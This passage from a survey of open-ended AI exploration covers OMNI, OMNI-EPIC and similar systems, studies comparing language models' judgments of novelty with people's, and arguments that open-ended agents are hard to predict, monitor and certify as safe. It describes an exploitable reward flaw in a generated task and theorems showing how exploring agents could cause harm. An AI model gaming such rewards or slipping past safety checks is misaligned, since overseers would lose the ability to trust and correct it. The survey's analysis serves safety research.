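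OMNI had more trouble with a variation of the Crafter test. The researchers gave each task several names, such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood", and the agent had to learn each name separately because it had no prior knowledge of language. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring. The agent learned 307 tasks with OMNI, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, and 389 with the oracle. When the researchers added a note to the prompt explaining that the agent did not understand synonyms, it learned 393 with OMNI. GPT-3's original judgments were reasonable for a person but didn't account for what this agent still had to learn, and people had to identify the problem.

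The OMNI experiments leave out danger. Zhang and colleagues removed enemies and the need for food from Crafter, and kept only the 15 of its 22 original tasks that they considered unrelated to survival. OMNI also has no term for risk, so a new but dangerous task would keep its full weight. A language model could presumably flag such tasks if prompted to, but OMNI prompts it only to judge whether tasks are interesting.

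The experiments also don't test whether a language model is harder to game than a formula. In Crafter and BabyAI, the tasks come from a fixed list and the agent earns its reward by completing them, so no part of the system is trained to win the model's approval. Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to do so would eventually find the model's flaws. They suggest updating the model with new human ratings as this happens.

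One experiment used an unlimited supply of tasks in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote code to check them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when randomly generated tasks were chosen by learning progress and none when tasks were chosen at random. But a random task could involve up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most random tasks were too hard, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with Voyager's random curriculum.

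### Letting models write the world as well

The simulated kitchen still limits what an agent can practise. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the simulated worlds too. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".

The system keeps an archive of the tasks it has tried, starting from three short descriptions. To create a new task, it picks an archived one at random, finds the tasks most similar to it, and gives them to a language model along with whether the agent learned each one. The model describes a new task that should be interesting and suitably difficult. It then writes Python code that sets up the task in a physics simulator, including the objects, the reward, the conditions that end an attempt and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.

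A language model then compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the system discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar earlier one. If the robot fails, the system can change the task, for instance by simplifying the world. If the robot still fails after a set number of changes, the system archives the task as a failure, which helps the model avoid proposing similar ones.

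In their longest run, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that a robot would master every task. None of the initial tasks contained moving objects, but over 200 rounds the system added tasks with moving platforms, levers and ball games with moving targets. This is good evidence that the models can propose varied tasks, but not that a robot could learn them.

Five shorter runs included training. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. Automatic checks determined whether the robot had learned a task. Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people to assess the robot's attempts, and the checks matched their assessments 72.7% of the time.

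The code for one task from the long run suggests how such errors arise. The robot has to clear a building site by picking up bricks, metal and wood and putting each piece in the right bin, while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. In the code, a piece counts as picked up when the robot touches it and as delivered when it touches the bin, which is a solid block. The robot gains 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each moment of contact with a vehicle, but collisions don't affect the success check. A robot could therefore pass by pushing every piece against the bins, even if it hit the bulldozer on the way. No robot trained on this task, so none had the chance to exploit these flaws.

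Faldor and colleagues measured variety by placing task descriptions on a two-dimensional map and counting how many cells they filled. Removing either the archive or every request for interesting tasks reduced variety. This supports the view that the language model's judgement contributes to variety, because the count does not depend on that judgement. Their measure of progress is less convincing because it counts tasks that the robot has learned and that a language model rates as interesting, which favours a system that already uses a language model to screen its tasks.

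### Judging goals, events and states

Other systems use a language model's judgement at different points in exploration. ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues introduced in 2023, describes the agent's situation to a language model, asks it to suggest goals the agent might pursue next, and rewards the agent for achieving any of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that ELLM, unlike OMNI, does not consider what the agent has already mastered.

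Motif has a language model judge events, showing it pairs of short messages from NetHack, a dungeon game with text-based graphics, and asking which event is better. Another network learns to predict these preferences and gives the agent an intrinsic reward based on its predictions, so the language model doesn't have to run during play. This saves computation, but the agent trains directly against a fixed copy of the model's preferences, which is where Goodhart's law applies most clearly.

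Intelligent Go-Explore builds on Go-Explore, an algorithm that kept an archive of the states it had reached in a game, returned to a promising one and explored from there. Go-Explore used hand-written rules to identify promising states. Intelligent Go-Explore uses a foundation model to decide which state to return to, what to try from there, and whether the result is worth adding to the archive.

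All three use the model's judgments before anyone knows whether the choices were useful. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) test the model's suggestions afterwards. A language model proposes new concepts for an agent to plan with, and the system keeps those that let the agent reach goals it could not reach before. They report that the resulting concepts carried over to new tasks better than what Motif learned.

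### Do models and people agree on what is interesting?

The case for all these systems depends on language models having absorbed human taste, and researchers have since tested this directly.

Models judged interest best in mathematics. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 language models and 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting they found school math competition problems. R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's ratings account for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. Comparing one half of the people with the other half gave 0.72, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as other people did.

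On closer inspection, the agreement between models and people looks weaker. People often found a hard problem dull or an easy one interesting, and the R² between a person's ratings of difficulty and interest averaged 0.47. For models that reason step by step before answering, it was about 0.9 or higher, so they nearly equated "interesting" with "hard". Only Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, came near the spread of people's ratings. When the researchers asked what generally makes a problem interesting, contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad used the whole scale for each possible reason, while most models gave almost the same answer every time.

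Agreement also fell sharply when language models had written the problems. The best model reached a correlation of 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11), and the sample was too small to rule out chance. Models that agreed with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at judging model-written ones. This result matters more for OMNI-EPIC than the encouraging one, because its judge sees only model-written tasks.

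Research ideas are a harder test, and in the largest study of them, language models judged them poorly. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the background to recent papers, then collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists who had written those papers. Three models rated the same hypotheses, and their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. They gave nearly every hypothesis a score slightly above the middle of the scale. Every existing automatic method was close to chance at the simpler task of picking the more novel of two hypotheses.

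Those three models date from 2025, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, to score the novelty of machine-learning ideas from 1 to 5. The scores clustered at 3 and 4, and most of the models never correctly identified an idea that experts had scored 1 or 5. Yet the models' written reasons covered roughly 60% to 80% of the experts' points. In tests on open models, a simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning beat the best alternative by 22% on average. The models seem to hold more information about novelty than their scores show, although even the best classifier reached only 25 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

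*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports a related bias in which models look for some novelty in an idea even when there is none. A judge with this bias would accept too many tasks. OMNI-EPIC's judge rejected only one of 23 tasks in the run with training, which may be because the proposals were good or because the judge rarely rejects tasks.

People also disagree with each other about novelty, so a language model shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier system, the Agentic Reviewer, whose scores correlated at 0.42 with those of human reviewers, about the same as the 0.41 correlation between the reviewers themselves. If that held generally, a language model would be as good a judge as another human reviewer.

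But models and people sometimes lean in opposite directions, which disagreement among people cannot explain. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions reconstructed from published papers with the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background. In 50 blind comparisons, two experts judged the paper's question less obvious 78% and 56% of the time, while two language models preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% and 52% of the time. The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and with the models in 22% to 40%. The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and unoriginal, though worded like research gaps. The study had only two experts, but the gap between them and the models is large.

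In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem, that a model's own judgments may be inconsistent. They took papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference that reviewers had agreed were original, and paired each with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then a year-old model. These pairs should have been easy to judge. A computer science professor who compared 30 of them preferred the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest model judge had got wrong.

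One prompt told the judges that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and it changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Whoever is right about novelty, at least one of two opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong. Some judges did well under other conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 89 out of 100 when it assessed the same ideas one at a time. But a change that helped one model often hurt another, and longer reasoning or access to related papers made little difference. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than several older models, even with unlimited web searches.

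These findings are compatible with OMNI's success in Crafter, because recognising that "collect 7 wood" repeats "collect wood" is much easier than telling an original research idea from a derivative one. An open-ended system may need only the easier judgement at first, but it will need the harder one once it has filtered out the obvious repeats. The optimists' case is therefore strongest for filtering out redundant tasks in small, well-described worlds, and much weaker for open-ended discovery.

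### Sameness in what models propose

A good judge can only choose among the tasks it receives, so a system also needs varied proposals. Bao and colleagues measured the similarity of the 26 models' hypotheses for the same paper. Models that answer without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow cluster of ideas, which the researchers call a "hivemind". Reasoning models covered a wider range and differed more from each other, which is encouraging because most newer systems use them.

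Scientists occasionally propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. All 26 models still did this less often than people did, probably because models learn from published papers, which mostly report positive findings.

Using several models as judges may help. When Mishra and colleagues pooled ratings from three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3, the spread of those ratings matched the spread of people's ratings about as closely as one group of people matched another. Pooling o3 with GPT-5 did not help, so the benefit depends on how the models differ.

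Another option is to train the judge on human ratings, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that scientists had rated as more novel 69% of the time, while the best general-purpose judges stayed near 50%. For comparison, on a different task, pairs of human reviewers at scientific conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

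If a language model's judgments agreed more closely with people's, they would also reflect people's caution. When scientists in the study said which hypotheses they would take up, they gave a hypothesis's chance of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty, and they favoured ideas that resembled their own. A model with these preferences could, like people, pass over the unlikely-looking stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley described.

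## The case that open-ended agents are harder to predict and control

OMNI-EPIC used language models to propose and screen tasks for simulated robots to practise, and this process produced tasks that nobody had planned. Some researchers, several of whom build open-ended systems themselves, think this approach makes AI agents harder to predict and control than simple trial and error did.

### Three levels of incentive

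Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, gave an early account of the problem. Lehman also worked on novelty search and OMNI. They distinguish three levels at which a system can have a goal:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
- The explicit incentives are the pressures that the designer builds into the search, such as a reward for novelty.
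- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if those agents can learn for themselves.

In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward the result they want directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the choice of incentive is closer to a guess. The designer hopes that an incentive such as a reward for novelty will eventually lead to something useful, but doesn't know how.

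Ecoffet and colleagues use natural evolution to illustrate how a designer's aim, the explicit incentive and what agents come to want can all differ. They imagine that someone started evolution to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that aim. Humans evolved to want food and sex because these wants led to survival and children. But people now use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die of obesity or drug addiction than of hunger.

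OMNI-EPIC has the same kind of gap between what its designers wanted and what its code rewards. They wanted robots with worthwhile skills, but a robot could pass the building-site task even if it hit the bulldozer.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such gaps are always bad. They argue that most of what people value, such as justice and love, exists because humans stopped following evolution's incentive and began to question it. AI safety researchers usually try to tie an agent closely to the right objective, but a powerful agent tied to a slightly wrong one could do great damage. An agent that could recognize its goal as trivial might avoid doing that damage. Still, evolution offers a designer little reassurance, because the incentive to survive and reproduce didn't determine what humans would want instead.

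The designer of an open-ended search is therefore more like an economic regulator than a product designer. Ecoffet and colleagues note that small changes at the start could have effects nobody can foresee, but that such searches may also keep arriving at the same broad outcomes. In their examples, breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, while the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the original problem. One difference is that breeders can choose again in every generation, whereas nobody could remove the toads once they had spread. If this difference is what matters, control depends more on whether someone can keep intervening in a process than on how inventive the process is.

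### A definition of open-endedness

People have used "open-ended" loosely for decades. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a precise meaning. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything from programs to game strategies, and an observer tries to predict what will come later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

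Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, any future artifact will eventually be followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict later artifacts.

The novelty and learnability conditions each exclude a different kind of noisy television. Every frame of static is new in the ordinary sense, but static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that all patterns are equally likely, frames further ahead are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays surprising, but it fails the learnability condition because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict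 the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows everything about aircraft. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world. Its behaviour kept surprising people for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off.

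Hughes and colleagues also claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Such a system would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human. They argue that it would have to find solutions no person has found, which it could not get from a fixed set of human data. It would have to form ideas, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. If this is right, any superhuman AI would carry the risks of open-endedness.

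The argument is more convincing about how people would create such a system than about what the system must do afterwards. One of its examples is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo was open-ended during training, when it developed a series of strategies that kept surprising expert players, who could still learn from them. A frozen copy of the final version would still beat those experts, but it would produce no new strategies. A product that no longer changes should therefore be able to have superhuman ability, at least in a narrow field, and testers could take their time examining it. The risks of open-endedness would then fall mainly in the training period, unless the developers let the system keep learning after release.

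Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as "an ambitiously aggressive form of exploration". They hope that methods from safe exploration will carry over, but they see two further difficulties. First, open-ended systems often have no clear objective for a person to adjust, and they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". Second, people need to understand what a system produces in order to guide it, and this gets harder as the output becomes more complex. Once people can no longer understand the output, the system is no longer learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended for them. It might still be open-ended for itself or for another AI system with a better memory.

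### From novelty to failed safety checks

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, build an argument about safety on this definition. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An open-ended system always has artifacts ahead of it that are harder to predict than the ones before.
2. An inspector who examines the system today therefore can't foresee which later artifacts will be harmful. In a series of scientific discoveries, for example, one might help someone make a dangerous biological agent.
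3. So a safety check done today covers only artifacts like those the system has produced so far, and a system that passes may later become unsafe.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is fixed. An inspector who knows the reward has some basis for predicting what a trained agent will do, because the agent is more likely to do things that score well. An open-ended system has no fixed reward to reason from, and a reward for novelty pushes it away from its past behaviour.

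To state the last step formally, let R(t, T) be the harm that an inspector at time t expects from artifact T. The inspector accepts an artifact if R(t, T) is no more than some threshold ε. The check fails if the inspector accepts one artifact but a later artifact T* exceeds the threshold:

R(t, T) ≤ ε but R(t, T*) > ε, for some T* > T

Sheth and colleagues argue that rules that suited a system early on may stop working as the system and its surroundings change, and that agents that are each well behaved may still do harm together. They add that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a failure, because small early differences can grow until no two runs look alike. They also cite reported incidents with deployed agents and describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) similarly argues that a society of agents that keeps evolving in complete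 isolation cannot also keep its safety unchanged.

Sheth and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They answer that cooperation in a controlled experiment is weak evidence about a system that runs for a long time with few constraints, where group behaviour could also make failures worse. The second is that open-ended search makes AI more robust, for instance by inventing varied attacks to train against. They agree but point out that the same search can produce failures nobody tested for. The third is that constraints will either fail or stifle useful discoveries. They answer that they are not asking for broad limits on research, and that finding risks early could prevent heavier regulation later.

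These replies make a good case for studying the risks. They give less support to the stronger claim in the paper's full title, that safety must come before deployment, because that claim depends on how likely and how serious the failures are, and the formal argument can't establish either.

### Observers who stop and observers who keep watching

The novelty condition is about an observer who has stopped learning. Sheth and colleagues rely on it because a one-time safety check uses only what the inspector knows on the day of the check. But the same definition also requires an observer who keeps watching to predict better than one who has stopped. Their argument is therefore much stronger against one-off certification than against continuous monitoring, which they recommend.

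Novelty and learnability do not determine how much better the continuing observer does. Two invented systems satisfy both conditions. In system A, the expected error is T − t, so it depends only on how far ahead the observer is looking. In system B, it is T² − t².

| | Error on artifact 11, after seeing 10 | Error on artifact 100, after seeing only 10 | Error on artifact 100, after seeing 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
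| System A | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| System B | 21 | 9,900 | 199 |

An observer who keeps watching system A predicts each new artifact as well as the last. An observer who keeps watching system B predicts far better than one who stopped, but their predictions still get worse with every artifact. The definition guarantees that continued watching helps, but it may not help enough to keep predictions accurate. Whether real open-ended systems are more like A or B is an empirical question, and it matters more for safety than whether they meet the definition.

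People may also meet the learnability condition only for a while. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until they start to forget the earlier ones and can no longer follow the later ones. They suggest weakening the condition so that more experience has to help only most of the time. Without good records and software, a human monitor would probably meet this weaker condition at best.

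A system can also be unpredictable without being harmful. Professional players could not predict AlphaGo's moves, but anyone could predict that it would only place stones on a board. An inspector needs to predict harm, which can be much easier than predicting exactly what a system will produce. Sheth and colleagues' notation does not connect the measure of harm to the prediction error. If every artifact is harmless, the check never fails, however surprising the artifacts become. They acknowledge something close to this about misalignment, meaning a system that departs from human values. They write that its failure condition is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a notion of what people value.

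Another weakness of the formula for a failed check is that both of its estimates are the inspector's at time t, so it describes only an inspector who could already see that the later artifact would be too risky. It misses the more worrying case, in which the inspector wrongly expects the later artifact to be safe. Unpredictability makes that mistake more likely.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the definition for a different reason. A system can keep producing things that are new and learnable without getting better at anything. For example, an endless series of wallpaper patterns might meet the definition, but few people would consider it a safety concern. They propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this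 quantity growing in proportion to time, and so keep improving by learning more. An agent with a fixed number of actions can never do this, because it eventually needs no more information than it takes to identify the best one.

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is equivalent to an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, adds a hidden amount to the reward. The amounts average −1 and vary enough that about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. An agent can always earn more by finding more good switches. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, fails badly here. At each step, it makes a random guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. With endless untested switches, any guess makes endlessly many look good, and the method would turn on all of those. The more switches it can reach, the worse its expected reward becomes. Zhu and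 Van Roy prove that a modified version succeeds. The example is a simplified mathematical one, but it supports the worry about open-ended agents more directly than the argument from novelty does, because it shows that an exploration method that works well in a small environment can fail badly in an unlimited one.

### How predictable such searches have been

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing how predictable an open-ended search is by running it for a while, splitting it into several copies, and seeing how far the copies diverge. Biologists have long asked the same kind of question about evolution, such as whether human-level intelligence would appear again if life started over.

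*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a system in which a language model writes programs for Core War, a 1984 game where programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model repeatedly rewrites programs until it has one that can beat all the previous winners. A small change to a program can completely change the result of a fight, so individual results are very hard to predict.

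The broad outcome was more regular. Over many rounds, the winners got better at beating human-written programs they had not faced before, and winners from separate runs behaved more and more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to eyes, which evolved independently in mammals and insects. They also trained a simple statistical model to estimate, from a program's code alone, how well it would do against a wide range of opponents. The model explained about 46% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.461).

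This regularity is encouraging for forecasting where an open-ended search will end up, but part of it comes from the design. Each new program has to beat every earlier winner, so each added opponent changes the task less and the task gradually stabilizes. The programs are also rewarded for winning, and rewarding novelty instead would put less pressure on them to converge. An outcome can also be predictable without being good. In Core War, all the runs approach a general strategy for destroying other programs.

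Other evidence suggests that searches with language models can be less inventive than the argument from novelty assumes. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to get a better score. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. The most common kind of edit was adjusting a number.

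A person could use the same recordings to trace how the system reached a result, contrary to the claim that nobody can do this for open-ended systems. Each run had 100 rounds, but the line of descent from the starting program to the best one typically had only six steps for mathematical problems and four for programming contests, few enough for a person to read them all. Pelleriti and colleagues also saved the prompts and scores, so they could rerun any point with one thing changed.

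They could do this because the programs ran against fixed tests, and they left out any run they could not repeat. These systems also worked towards set scores, so they are only partly open-ended. Researchers can't reset the environment in the same way when an agent sends emails or changes a live website. Tracing a result seems to depend mostly on keeping good records when the environment is closed, and to be much harder when it isn't.

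Even a complete record may give little warning. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) restarted an evolving population of programs from different points in its history to measure how likely it was to solve a problem from each one. The chance of success sometimes rose without a rise in the population's score. If the same is true of harmful outcomes, a monitor who watches only the score could miss the moment when one becomes likely. Restarting the search many times could reveal that moment, but this takes a lot of computation and again requires an environment that people can reset.

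### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent which can never stop trying things ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Their theorem comes closest to a proof that exploration is dangerous in itself, but how much it matters for agents built on language models depends on its assumptions.

The guarantee is called strong asymptotic optimality. Let V be the reward an agent can expect in future, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and giving less weight to the distant future. Let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

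V* − V → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1

Both quantities are measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as possible inside the trap. This makes the guarantee quite weak, yet requiring an agent to do well eventually is still enough to doom it.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent initially treats every computable environment as possible. The second, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, is that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

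The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan, such as jumping off a roof, exactly n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second world could be identical to the real one until attempt n + 1 and then give the maximum reward forever. In that world, V* is 1 at every such chance. But the agent never makes that attempt, so V is the same as in the real world, where it stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption. The gap between V* and V never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try the plan infinitely often.

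If every attempt carries at least a fixed minimum risk of destruction, the agent can survive only if destruction becomes impossible. A weaker guarantee, which requires the gap to close only on average, leads to nearly the same result.

The proof works for any event that would show up in the agent's observations, not just destruction. If the event is an injury to a bystander, the agent would eventually cause the injury or lose the ability to cause it. An injury matters more for AI safety than a broken machine, which people can replace.

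No existing language-model agent has this guarantee, and nobody is trying to give it one. The theorem also sets no deadline, so "eventually" could be much longer than any agent will run. More importantly, the theorem need not apply to an agent that weighs evidence, because such an agent can decide that some experiments aren't worth repeating. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, a safe one that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The reward at each step counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier.

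Always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5. At the very start, there is a 25% chance that the risky action already works. Trying it once is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

because a failed attempt costs one step's reward and leaves 0.45. So the agent should explore. But suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. From then on the agent should stick with the safe action, even though it will never find out if the date does come.

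The optimists are right that prior knowledge changes the problem. A language model starts with far more knowledge than this agent. It has learned from text that people who jump off roofs get hurt, so it can reject the plan without trying it. If it gives almost no weight to the possibility that one more jump will bring endless reward, the proof no longer applies.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent choosing between two actions it hasn't tried, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, the agent can't tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. The paper sorts existing solutions into three kinds: assuming the agent can recover from every mistake, giving it enough knowledge in advance, or letting it ask for help.

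Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice. It asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones.

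Rewarding novelty makes such methods harder to use, because it sends the agent towards unfamiliar situations. An agent that asks for help in every such situation would have to keep asking. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. This protects it from irreparable mistakes, but if every situation is far from what it knows, it cannot explore safely. A language model's knowledge of danger is similarly limited. It covers roofs and electrical outlets because people have written about them, but it is likely to be weakest in the new situations that a novelty-seeking agent is built to find.

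## The case that today's language-model agents are not really curious

An agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations is hard to keep safe, but Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues doubt that today's language-model agents do this. They apply the standard from Schmidhuber's early work on artificial curiosity, in which a curious machine has a model of its world and acts to improve it. They argue that current agents only vary their outputs at random. Experiments on small models mostly support their view, but some stronger models explore widely when given no task and learn from what they find.

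### Varied outputs from a fixed model

A language model in use is a fixed function. Once training has set its weights, it turns any given text into probabilities for the next token (roughly a word or part of a word). People who want more variety can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also have a program search a tree of possible reasoning steps, or add retrieved documents to the prompt. These methods change the model's input or how a program selects from its output, but not the function itself.

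An agent gets new information as it acts, because each observation is added to the language model's input. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration and contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which some part of the system learns from the agent's observations to predict the environment better. They think curiosity needs both. The part that makes the predictions could be a list of written hypotheses or a second network, so an agent could in principle be curious even if its language model is never retrained.

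### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet these requirements:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own outputs don't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent has just observed. Knowledge from earlier training or from a document it looked up doesn't count.
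3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What the agent learned stays available after the observations have dropped out of the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can read at once.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject somebody else gave it. The fifth applies only to open-ended agents, which have to come up with good questions as well as answers.

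Their example is an agent that investigates a new material. An agent that merely samples would generate varied hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and add each failed experiment to its context. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each one predicts for each possible experiment, and run the most informative experiment. If one hypothesis puts the melting point at 200 degrees and another at 300, the agent would learn more by heating the material to 250 degrees than to 100, where both hypotheses predict that it stays solid. It would then revise its hypotheses and use the result to choose its next experiment.

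The updating requirement is hard to check in a language model because its training already covers so much. An agent that correctly predicts the boiling point of water has probably learned nothing from its own experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the agent with a control agent that never received the observations. If the agent has learned from them, its errors on new cases should fall by more than the control's. Researchers could test whether the agent acts to learn by offering it actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing if it chooses the more informative one. They could test retention by clearing the context but keeping the agent's stored notes, then clearing both. The agent should stay accurate after the first step but not after the second.

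These tests are meant for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Until someone tests such a system, Amayuelas and colleagues would say only that nobody has shown it to be curious.

### How existing systems measure up

Amayuelas and colleagues judge whether an agent is curious from its design alone when that design can be inspected. Voyager's skill library and Reflexion's notes on past mistakes change what those agents do later. But neither system has a component that makes predictions about the world and scores them, so neither can choose an action in order to correct a bad prediction.

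Voyager prompts GPT-4 for new tasks, but a new task can have an entirely predictable result. When GPT-4 already knows a recipe, making the item adds to Voyager's collection but teaches it almost nothing. Some training methods that their designers call curiosity-driven are even further from the definition, because they compute the bonus from the model's own output and so measure nothing about the environment.

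Amayuelas and colleagues have a different objection to the AI Scientist, which automates research projects, and AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs towards a better score. They credit both with impressive results, and both can set subgoals, but people supply the problem or the search space, which stays fixed. This shows only that the systems are not fully open-ended, because by the paper's own definition an agent can be curious about a problem that a person has chosen.

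Three systems come closer to real curiosity. Without changing the language model's weights, WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about how its environment behaves, revises them after each round of observations, and picks actions using only an intrinsic reward. Plain prediction error worked best as that reward. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate, a difficulty Bhaskara and Wang also met in their noisy-television world. SENSEI trains a world model and sends the agent where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery elicits a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search for large changes in that belief.

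None of the three systems fully chooses what to investigate. People define the kinds of hypotheses WorldLLM can consider, and SENSEI's criteria for what is interesting are fixed before exploration begins. AutoDiscovery picks its own questions, but only about datasets that people provide. Still, the three systems show that current technology can meet the other requirements. The claim that agents are not curious is therefore about how people usually build them, and it could soon be out of date.

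### Objections

The most serious objection is that language models learn while in use. A model's predictions often improve as its context fills with relevant observations, and some researchers interpret this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning may satisfy the first two requirements. They reply that the model doesn't choose actions based on what it would learn from them, and that it loses the improvement when the observations leave the context window.

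They also write that no change in prompting or sampling can fix either failure. This is hard to reconcile with their own framework, which lets an agent keep its predictions as written hypotheses anywhere in the system. A prompt could tell an agent to write down competing hypotheses, pick the experiment that best distinguishes between them and save the result to a file. Experiments would need to test whether a model does this well.

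Amayuelas and colleagues describe work by Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), who trained a policy to choose whatever would most help a frozen model learn from its context. The policy worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment, which excludes most of what agents do.

A second objection is that coding and web agents already run commands, see the results and adjust. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction gives an agent the chance to learn but doesn't guarantee that it will. They cite Engländer and colleagues (2026), who found that agents often discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

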